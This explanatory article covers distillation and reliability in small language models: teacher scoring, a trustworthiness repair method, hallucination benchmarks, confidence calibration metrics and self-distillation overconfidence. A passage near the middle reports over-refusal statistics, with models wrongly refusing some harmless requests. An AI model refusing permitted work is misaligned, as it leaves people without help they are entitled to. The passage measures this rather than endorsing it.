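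On-policy distillation relies on the teacher to score what the student writes, so the researchers also checked how unaltered teachers scored right and wrong answers by the same student to the same question. Qwen3-8B gave the wrong answer the better score on 36% of the maths questions, 48% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 60% of those in SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. The larger Qwen3-32B did no better on the two knowledge tests. Gemma teachers did so less often, on 22% to 39% of questions. Each score is a sum over all the words in an answer, so differences in length may explain part of this. Still, this kind of training can push a student towards wrong answers on difficult subjects, and a larger teacher may not prevent it.

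Zhan and colleagues also used the method in reverse, rewarding the teacher for writing text to which a small model assigns *high* probability. The Qwen student distilled from this teacher averaged 61.5% on the maths problems and 54.6% on MMLU-Pro, well above the ordinary distilled student in the table. Much of the loss in reliability is therefore avoidable, at least for someone who can fine-tune the teacher.

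### Repairing a student afterwards

Most people who use a distilled model can't change its teacher model or how it was distilled. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose a repair that needs only the distilled model itself. Their premise is that distillation can make a model less truthful or less ethical even when its ordinary scores don't drop.

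The study compares students before and after the repair, but reports no scores for the teachers or for the students before distillation. It therefore can't show whether distillation reduced truthfulness, or by how much.

The repair starts from pairs of answers to the same question, one good and one bad. For example, the good answer to a question about fortune cookies is that they originated in San Francisco, and the bad one is that they came from China. The method then looks for a new version of the student that keeps this total as small as possible:

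$$\text{change in predictions on ordinary text} \;+\; \beta \times \text{preference loss} \;+\; \tfrac{\lambda}{2} \times (\text{change in parameters})^2$$

The preference loss falls as the good answer becomes more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the bad one. The other two terms keep the model close to the original, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms. The ordinary text can come from any suitable public dataset, so the original training data isn't needed. In practice, the researchers make one calculated update that avoids the parameters that ordinary predictions depend on most.

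The tests covered six student models with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters, distilled from GPT-2 and Qwen teachers with at most 1.8 billion. Their ethics scores improved by 5.3% to 8.6% and their truthfulness scores by 1.6% to 6.1%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, worsened by at most 1.6% and sometimes improved slightly.

Those percentages are relative changes in a logarithm of odds, not gains in accuracy, and their size depends on where the score started. In the largest GPT-2 student, the ethics score went from −3.51 to −3.81 and the truthfulness score from 6.29 to 5.99. Both fell by 0.30 (lower is better), but the first change counts as an 8.6% improvement and the second as 4.8%. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds of the bad answer against the good one, as its direction suggests, a fall of 0.30 reduces those odds by about a quarter. On that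 reading, the repaired model would still give the false answers a higher probability than the true ones.

Shubham and colleagues don't compare their method with simpler fine-tuning on the same pairs, and their students are very small by 2026 standards. The method seems to shift a student's behaviour in a chosen direction with little compute and without much loss of its other abilities, but the student is still far less reliable than its teacher.

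### Inventing an answer or declining

Preferring a true answer to a false one is different from admitting to having no answer. AA-Omniscience tests the latter with difficult factual questions from 42 subjects, including law, health and software. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partly correct, and saying "I'm not certain" counts as declining. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is

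$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

The denominator includes every question the model failed to get fully right. This only approximates what the model doesn't know, because it leaves out lucky guesses and includes mistakes on facts the model knows. The benchmark also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

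The table gives results from late 2025, when Jackson and colleagues published the first version, and from the harder version 1.1 of October 2026. The figures for wrong answers and some other entries are calculated from the published results. The last column gives right answers as a share of all right and wrong answers.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right when it answers |
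|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 54% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested, including the larger Claude models Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Haiku, the cheapest Claude model of its generation, answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as Opus 4.1 but declined to answer much more often. Its low hallucination rate could easily mislead buyers into thinking its answers were the most trustworthy.

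When Haiku 4.5 gave an answer, it was right 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Opus 4.1. Haiku invented an answer to a smaller share of the questions it couldn't answer (its hallucination rate), but there were many more of those questions. Haiku would have needed a hallucination rate of about 17% for its answers to be as reliable as Opus's. A model that knows less needs a lower hallucination rate to be equally reliable, so comparing hallucination rates alone makes small models look more reliable than they are.

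### Does caution come with size?

More accurate models don't necessarily decline to answer more often. Within the Claude range of late 2025, the larger model answered more questions correctly but declined less often. In version 1.1, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but its hallucination rate is six times that of Gemini 4 Carbon, which is somewhat less accurate. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' ranking, at 4%. It isn't among the three models with the best net scores, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, at least ten percentage points below Carbon.

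Willingness to decline also changes from one release to the next, which suggests that training is a major cause. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token and may be a larger model, so size could have played some part. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without sources to consult. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Anthropic describes hallucination in Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, although it still rates the model's overall alignment below that of its recent Opus and Mythos models.

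A small model's hallucination rate is therefore hard to predict from the rates of other models by the same developer. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1 came from one developer, yet their rates differed by more than 20 points. GPT-6 Luna has the same types of training data as Astra, but its rate could still be higher or lower than Astra's 51%. The low rate of Haiku 4.5 is also weak evidence about Haiku 5.5, which is much more capable and costs far less to run.

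Other published results for Haiku 5.5 don't settle the question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) gives the model's rating on GDPval-AA, in which judges compare two models' work on professional tasks without knowing which model did it. Haiku 5.5 is rated 1,620, compared with 1,840 for Sonnet 5.5 and 1,437 for GPT-6 Luna. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Sonnet's work would win about 78% of its comparisons with Haiku's. The rating is a useful measure of overall quality, but a well-presented report can win a comparison even if one of its figures is invented.

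Refusals on safety grounds are also a separate matter. In tests where the models operated a computer, Haiku 5.5 refused about 83% of harmful requests, and Pogorelec notes that this rate was higher than Sonnet 5.5's or Opus 5.5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 likewise reports that the model refused malicious requests least often of those tested as agents. A model that readily refuses to help with surveillance may still make up a court case, because it can recognize a harmful request without knowing the limits of its own knowledge.

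A company choosing between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, or between Luna and Astra, can measure the difference in reliability itself. The test should mix questions that the company's documents answer with similar ones they don't, and both models should have the same explicit permission to say "I don't know". Safety refusals, including needless ones, should be counted separately from "I don't know" answers. Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5, and counting such refusals as admissions of ignorance would make a model look more cautious than it is.

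## Scoring a model's confidence in its own answers

Declining to answer is a crude form of self-assessment because it sorts questions into only two groups. A confidence score gives every answer a number, ideally the probability that the answer is right. If the scores are reliable, a user with time to check only 50 of 500 answers can pick the 50 with the lowest scores.

A model's confidence scores can show poor calibration, poor discrimination, or both. A model is poorly calibrated if, for example, it states 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time. It discriminates poorly if its wrong answers get scores as high as its right ones.

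### The metrics, on three invented models

Three models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.95 every time, and model B gives 0.60 every time. Model C gives 0.9 on 50 questions, of which it gets 42 right, and 0.4 on the other 50, of which it gets 18 right.

Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

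$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)$$

Overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others, so a gap of zero doesn't guarantee good calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids most of this by grouping answers into bins with similar confidence and averaging the size of the mismatch in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|$$

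Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$. For all three measures, values closer to zero are better.

Discrimination needs a different kind of measure. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and call their confidences $c^+$ and $c^-$. As *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is

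$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-)$$

A value of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Strict pairwise ranking uses only the first term, so ties add nothing.

| Model | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: always 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0 |
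| C: 0.9 or 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

For model C, the 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 42 × 32 = 1,344 of them, or 56%. Another 912 pairs (38%) are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75.

Model B is perfectly calibrated and would rank above C on calibration error alone, but its confidence scores don't help a user choose which answers to check. A user who checked half of B's answers would find about 20 of its 40 mistakes, the same as by picking at random. Checking the 50 answers to which C gave a confidence of 0.4 would find 32 mistakes.

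Strict ranking is useful because many models give only a few round numbers, and most pairs can be tied even when the AUROC is respectable. But adding a tiny random amount to each of B's scores would raise its strict ranking from 0 to about 0.5 without adding any information, so strict ranking should be reported alongside the AUROC, not in place of it.

The Brier score combines both properties. When all answers in a bin have the same confidence, it splits exactly into three parts:

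$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + a(1-a)$$

Reliability is the average squared difference between each bin's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy $a$, so it is higher when the confidence score separates good answers from bad ones. For C the sum is 0.0026 − 0.0576 + 0.24 = 0.185. B scores zero on both reliability and resolution.

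Real confidence scores can resemble B's. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On 842 questions, the models' stated confidence (adjusted beforehand to fit their accuracy) had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for a score based on agreement between repeated answers. But the agreement score had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score. The adjusted stated confidence had a low ECE largely because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy.

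ECE also depends on the number of bins. In the same study, a third kind of score had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10, so published ECE figures are comparable only if the binning was the same.

### Four ways to get a score

Most methods for scoring a model's confidence belong to one of four families. The main practical constraint is access to the model's internal values. Of the 27 methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares, 16 need these values and so don't work on a model that returns only text.

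#### Asking for a number

The method that uses the fewest resources is to ask the model to write a probability next to its answer. This stated confidence requires only access to the model's text output and a few extra tokens. It is distinct from how certain the rest of the wording sounds.

The most common problem with stated confidence is that models give nearly every answer a high number. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, 13,121 of 15,000 responses had a stated confidence of 90 or more out of 100. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

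A model's stated confidence also depends heavily on how the tester asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean that two formats put the answers in the same order. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass earned nothing, so answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The models still passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90. These are small models from a single family, and larger ones may be more consistent. Even so, a tester should use the same prompt for every model.

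It also matters when a model is asked for its confidence. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models both before and after they answered. On mathematics, the average AUROC for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.61 before the answer to 0.77 after it. For five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

#### Reading token probabilities

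The probabilities of the tokens in an answer can also serve as a confidence score, with almost no extra computation. The usual score is their geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because of their length. The method works only with interfaces that return these probabilities.

The score measures confidence in a particular string of words, not in the answer itself. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Berlin's the capital of Germany" and "The capital of Germany is Berlin!", which express the same fact but divide the model's probability between them. A model may therefore be sure of the fact and still give each sentence a low probability. Reasoning models can have the opposite problem. Their final line may only repeat an answer already reached in the written reasoning, so it can have a high probability even if the reasoning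 was wrong.

The text before an answer also changes its token-probability score. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and read its token probabilities in different contexts, using five open models and four sets of questions. After the bare question, the average score was 0.149 and the average AUROC was 0.568. After the prompt that had produced the answer, these rose to 0.732 and 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so it outperformed token probabilities only when they were read after the bare question. It therefore makes sense to read the probabilities after the prompt that generated the answer.

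#### Counting agreement between samples

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree with the most common one as the confidence score. If 8 of 10 answers are "Canberra", the confidence is 0.8. This requires only the model's text output and a way to recognize when differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Checking agreement across ten samples costs about ten times as much as generating one answer, which can cancel the savings from using a cheap model. The method also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the wrong answer then gets the highest confidence score. Jawad and Caragea (2026) tested agreement in *CaliDist*, using 15 samples per question on Qwen3-8B. On four classification tasks, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.53, barely above chance, even though agreement had been the most informative signal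 in Ghosh and colleagues' tests. A quick trial on the intended task is a better guide than either result.

Two samples may be enough to score a model's confidence if their agreement is combined with the confidence the model states. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, averaged the share of samples that gave the majority answer with the confidence stated for that answer. With two samples, this raised the average AUROC in mathematics across three reasoning models to 0.84, from 0.71 for a single stated confidence. It also beat using agreement or stated confidence alone with eight samples. Gains in other subjects were about half as large.

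One of the three models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, counts as distilled because it learned from R1's written reasoning. Its average in mathematics rose from 0.78 to 0.87, the highest of the three. Much of its lead came from a set of only 60 competition problems, and on the larger GSM8K set of school problems, all three models' stated confidence performed about equally. The distilled model's stated confidence clearly contained useful information, but the study didn't include R1, so it can't show whether the distilled model judges its own answers less well than R1 does.

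#### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For activations $h$, a linear probe calculates

$$p(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on answers already marked right or wrong. Running the probe costs little, but it requires the model's weights and a set of marked answers. This suits a team that trained its own student and rules out most commercial models. Kale could test GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 only by asking them.

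On the open models, probes applied after the answer had a higher AUROC than the models' stated confidence, by 0.10 for factual questions, 0.07 for mathematics and 0.15 for logic. Their calibration error was lower by 0.17, 0.06 and 0.18, respectively. Unlike the stated confidence, the probes were trained on graded answers, so some of the improvement in calibration may reflect only that advantage.

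A probe can also learn to recognize hard questions instead of detecting what the model knows. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before a model answered, whether its sampled answers would disagree. For 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual test, a simple classifier using only the question's words did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. A probe that recognizes hard questions might still be useful on familiar questions, but it could fail when the topics change, so any test of a probe should include a question-only classifier for comparison.

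#### The four methods side by side

Hager and colleagues tested all four approaches on two open models, using MMLU (academic questions) and SocialIQA (questions about social situations). The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Method | Llama-3B, MMLU | Ministral-8B, MMLU | Llama-3B, SocialIQA | Ministral-8B, SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
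| 20 samples, grouped by meaning | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Predictor trained on activations | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

None of these scores is good. Sampling had the best score or nearly the best every time, but on MMLU with Llama-3B it did almost the same as token probabilities, which need a twentieth of the computation. Accuracy also varied somewhat between methods, so differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

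### Temperature scaling

If a score is too high across the board, there is a simple repair. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores (logits) by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. If the model gives option $i$ the raw score $s_i$, the adjusted probability of option $y$ is

$$p_T(y) = \frac{e^{s_y/T}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/T}}$$

Temperature scaling uses the same operation as the temperature setting for sampling, but it changes only the reported probability, not the answer. A temperature $T$ above 1 moves probabilities away from 0 and 1. A tester chooses the $T$ that makes the right answers most probable on a set of questions with known answers, kept separate from the test.

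The same idea works on a single stated number if it is first converted to log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Model A's confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. Dividing by $T = 7.26$ gives 0.405, the log-odds of 0.60. Temperature scaling has therefore made model A's confidence the same as model B's. The calibration error falls from 0.35 to zero and the Brier score from 0.3625 to 0.24, while the AUROC stays at 0.5.

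Dividing the log-odds of two answers by the same positive number doesn't change which one has the higher confidence, so AUROC and strict ranking can't change. The same holds for any other rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. Kim and Kang use this to show that a new context does more than shift token probabilities up or down, because the AUROC changed and so the order of the answers must have changed too.

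The guarantee covers a single score, not a set of option probabilities. Suppose the option probabilities are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 on one question, and 0.58, 0.42 and almost zero on another. The first question's top answer has the higher confidence. At $T = 2$, the top probabilities become about 0.46 and 0.54, so the order reverses. Any resulting gain in AUROC is incidental, because $T$ is the same for every question.

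Rescaling is most useful for a model with the opposite profile to B's. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 but a calibration error of 0.331. Its probabilities were much too high, but they ranked the answers usefully, which rescaling can't do.

### Using distraction instead

Jawad and Caragea developed a method that adjusts the model's confidence in each answer separately, based on how well the answer withstands misleading text. They first record the model's answer and its confidence, $p_0$. They then ask again once for each option the model rejected, adding text that favours that option. The added text can be a false claim ("Wikipedia claims that the answer is…"), a leading question ("Do you think the answer could be…?") or a misleading sentence inserted into the material itself.

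If the $k$ distracted runs produce confidences $p_1$ to $p_k$, the method calculates

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,:\,\text{answer changed}} p_j, \qquad \delta = \left|\,p_0 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j p_j\right|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is high if the model often switches to another answer with confidence, $\delta$ is the change in its average confidence, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. After rescaling $\lambda$ to run from 0 to 10, the method multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1:

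$$\text{new confidence} = \frac{p_0}{1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)}}$$

A set of 200 questions with known answers determines the rescaling and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In one of Jawad and Caragea's illustrations, which skips the rescaling, a model starts with a confidence of 0.9 and mostly keeps its answer, but its confidence drops to an average of 0.4 under distraction. With $\mu = 0.1$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, $\lambda$ is 1.8 and the new confidence is about 0.41.

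They tested the method on the stated confidence of Phi-4-mini and Gemma-3 4B. Gemma-3 4B is documented as distilled. The table shows averages over five benchmarks for the most effective type of distraction, the inserted sentence.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 18.6% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 22.9% | 12.8% | 29.1% | 23.4% |

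Calibration error fell by more than 40% in both models. But Phi-4-mini's Brier score barely improved, which suggests that the method mostly lowered the model's confidence and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The comparison also favored the method, because the original stated confidence scores were not adjusted. A fairer baseline would rescale them using the same 200 questions.

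Unlike temperature scaling, the method can improve the order of the answers, because the multiplier differs from one question to the next. Some evidence suggests that it does so when it starts from the model's token probabilities. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC rose on all four tasks tested, for example from 0.70 to 0.78 on CommonsenseQA.

But the multiplier is always below 1, so the method can't help an underconfident model. That probably explains why the calibration error of Gemini 2.0 Flash's stated confidence on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, stayed at 22.6% with all three types of distraction. Averaged over three benchmarks, the best version lowered calibration error by less than one percentage point for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

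Distraction takes three extra runs for a question with four options and nine for one with ten, which is still fewer than the 15 samples used for the agreement scores. Open questions have no list of options, so the tester has to invent wrong answers. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1 8B, distraction gave a slightly lower calibration error than agreement (5.5% against 6.1%) but a much worse Brier score (14.1% against 7.8%), so agreement was the better score for that task.

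### Comparing a student with its teacher

Every metric in this section depends on the questions as well as the model. If a test included only the 50 questions on which model C gives 0.9, model C's AUROC would be 0.5 instead of 0.75, because all its scores would be tied. Calibration error also depends on how difficult the questions are. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested Gemma-2-9B, another distilled model, on two sets of factual questions. Its accuracy was 34 points higher on the easier set and its calibration error was 35 points lower, about what one would expect if its average confidence was the same on both sets.

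A student and its teacher should therefore answer the same questions, with the same prompt and the same method of scoring confidence. Even then, a difference in accuracy can make one model look better calibrated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this for models that give the same confidence $q$ to every answer. With accuracy $a$,

$$\text{ECE} = |a-q|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

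If a teacher is right 88% of the time and its student 84% of the time, and both always state 95% confidence, the teacher's calibration error and overconfidence gap are both 0.07, and the student's are both 0.11. Their Brier scores are 0.11 and 0.15, respectively. The student looks worse on all three measures, although the two models state their confidence in the same way.

AUROC and strict ranking don't have this problem, because they compare right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many of each there are. Accuracy still affects them indirectly. The teacher gets some questions right that the student gets wrong, so its remaining mistakes may be on harder questions, and those mistakes may be easier or harder to recognize. A very accurate model also makes too few mistakes to be scored this way. The rheumatology study calculated AUROC only for models with at least five right and five wrong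 answers, and on one exam GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few errors to qualify.

Yang and colleagues propose two main corrections. The first keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If the teacher and student share 410 right answers and 50 wrong ones out of 500, this leaves 460 questions on which their accuracy is identical. The second keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers so that its accuracy matches the less accurate model's. In the example, each of the teacher's right answers counts 0.84/0.88 = 0.95 times and each wrong one 0.16/0.12 = 1.33 times. The teacher's calibration error then rises to 0.11, the same as the student's.

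These corrections often change the result. Yang and colleagues compared small and large models from the same families using the models' stated confidence, and reweighting reversed the calibration ranking in up to 53% of cases. Part of the larger models' apparent advantage in judging their answers came from getting more answers right.

Reweighting can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated, though. Suppose the teacher always stated 0.88 confidence and the student always stated 0.84, and each was right that often. Both would be perfectly calibrated, but reweighting the teacher's accuracy down to 84% would give it a calibration error of 0.04. A comparison should report both the reweighted and uncorrected errors, because users need the uncorrected one to decide how far to trust a particular model's stated confidence.

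Neither model has an advantage in accuracy on the 50 questions that both got wrong, so comparing their average confidence on those questions shows which model is more sure of its mistakes.

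## How distillation training changes confidence, and how to correct it

A student can become overconfident for two main reasons. The teacher may be overconfident, so a student that imitates it well becomes overconfident too. Or the teacher may have had information during training that the student won't have in use, such as the worked solution, so the student learns a level of certainty that is justified only with that information.

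The two causes need different fixes. Recalibrating the teacher helps with the first but not the second, because a teacher that can see the solution can be perfectly calibrated and still teach the student the wrong level of confidence.

### Copying an overconfident teacher

If a teacher gives its chosen answers an average probability of 95% but is right only 70% of the time, logit distillation trains the student to give its answers an average probability of 95% too. In response distillation, the student copies phrases such as "Confidence: 95%" along with the rest of the teacher's text.

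*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) measured the effect on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer options each. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, and the student was DeBERTa-v3-base, a text classifier about one-eightieth of its size. Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its top option, not a confidence score it writes out.

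One student trained on the teacher's output probabilities. Another trained on the probabilities from a probe, which had learned to pick the right option from the activations in all 28 of the teacher's layers.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Ordinary student | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Probe on the teacher | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 |
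| Student trained from the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The teacher's output poorly reflected the information in its activations. The probe was more accurate and much better calibrated than that output, and the probe's student kept most of the improvement in calibration.

The evidence that the ordinary student copied its overconfidence from the teacher is weaker. Its gap was smaller than the teacher's, and small classifiers can become overconfident without any teacher. A student trained only on the right answers scored 29.3%, but Brown and Russell don't report its confidence. If its confidence was also near 48%, the teacher would not be the cause.

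The probe also had the advantage of being trained on the correct answers. Using those answers to rescale the teacher's probabilities before distillation might have removed much of the gap, and would be an easy comparison to add. Both students also scored not far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about students that can do the task.

### Learning from a teacher that has seen the solution

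The second cause arises in self-distillation, a type of on-policy distillation where the same model is both teacher and student. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees a hint. This works because the model is stronger with a hint than without one.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, examined two versions of self-distillation. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the hint is a correct answer from the dataset. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), it is usually one of the student's own attempts that passed an automatic check. In both, the model writes a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer, and training covers that number as well as the rest of the output.

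Suppose the student gets a question right 4 times in 10. An accurate stated confidence would be 0.4. In this invented example, the student writes "0.4" in 70% of its answers and "1.0" in the rest, for an average of 0.58. The teacher, with the solution in view, would write "1.0" 98% of the time and "0.4" only 2% of the time. Treating each number as a single token, the on-policy loss for it is

$$0.7 \ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.02} + 0.3 \ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.98} = 2.49 - 0.36 = 2.13$$

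Nearly all of the penalty comes from the student writing "0.4", even though that was the right number. The loss reaches zero only when the student also writes "1.0" 98% of the time, which makes its average stated confidence 0.99.

The change in the overconfidence gap depends on how much the student's accuracy improves during the same training. Before training, the student's confidence is 0.58 and its accuracy is 0.40, a gap of 0.18. After training, its confidence is 0.99. If its accuracy is still 0.40, the gap grows to 0.59. If its accuracy rises to 0.90, the gap shrinks to 0.09, even though its confidence rose for a bad reason.

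### The three propositions

Zhang and colleagues prove three statements about this kind of training. Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the teacher's chance when it is also given hint $z$.

The first proposition is that no rule based on the question alone can reproduce the teacher's chance of being right, because that chance also depends on the hint. Suppose half of all possible hints raise the chance to 0.7 and the other half lower it to 0.1. The student isn't given the hint, so the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.4, which is also the student's own success rate.

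The second is that a useful hint makes the teacher's answers less varied. Entropy, written $H$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and for answers $A$ the proposition is

$$H(A \mid x,z) < H(A \mid x)$$

on average over questions and hints. Training on the teacher's scores therefore pushes the student to concentrate its probability on fewer answers than its own knowledge supports.

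The third gives the direction of the error. If the people running the training choose hints that help, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mu_T(x,z) - \mu(x)\right] > 0$$

In the example, the teacher's success rate with only the good hints is 0.7, which is 0.3 too high as a target for the student's confidence.

The mathematics is correct, but the third result follows almost directly from the assumption that hints help. The first result alone doesn't imply overconfidence, because good and bad hints average out to the student's own success rate; the upward bias comes from selecting the hints. The propositions also compare the teacher with the current student, while training is meant to raise $\mu(x)$. They show that the target is too high for the current student, but not that the student's gap will be larger after training than before.

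### What happened to the gap

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on a tool-use task, in which the model must choose the right software function and fill in its inputs. Each cell below gives accuracy (%), mean stated confidence (%) and the overconfidence gap (points), in that order.

| Model and task | Before training | After SDFT | After SDPO |
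|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0 / 89.7 / 58.7 | 49.1 / 97.2 / 48.1 | 80.6 / 93.5 / 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 64.7 / 97.1 / 32.4 | 67.6 / 99.6 / 32.0 | 66.2 / 97.3 / 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8 / 83.1 / 49.3 | 45.2 / 88.2 / 43.0 | 63.0 / 94.9 / 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 54.4 / 91.1 / 36.7 | 67.6 / 98.1 / 30.5 | 68.0 / 98.5 / 30.5 |

The study's table shows that the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight comparisons. Mean confidence rose each time, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more. On science questions, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 49.6 points and its confidence by only 3.8. These results contradict the study's main claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse, and its statement that the gap grew in almost all settings.

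Some of these changes are too small to matter. The tool-use accuracies before training and after SDFT are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests that the test had only 68 questions. If so, a single question changes accuracy by about 1.5 points, which is more than either change in Qwen3-8B's gap on that task.

The claim has better support on tasks that the training didn't cover. After SDFT on tool use, Olmo's accuracy on chemistry fell from 33.8% to 32.9% while its confidence rose from 83.1% to 90.3%, widening the gap between them by 8 points. The gap also widened in the other three such tests, but by less than a point each. We would expect this pattern if expressed confidence transfers to new tasks more easily than skill does, although only one of the four increases is large.

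Training can also make confidence less useful without changing the gap. On the tool task, SDFT left Qwen3-8B's gap at 32 points, but strict pairwise ranking fell from 0.396 to 0.085. The model gave nearly the same confidence for every answer, so users could no longer use it to pick out the doubtful ones. By contrast, SDPO improved the ranking for both models on both tasks.

Part of the effect may come from how the researchers set up the hints. In the published SDFT prompt for the tool task, the example answer shown to the teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The teacher would tend to repeat that number even if seeing the solution did not affect its certainty.

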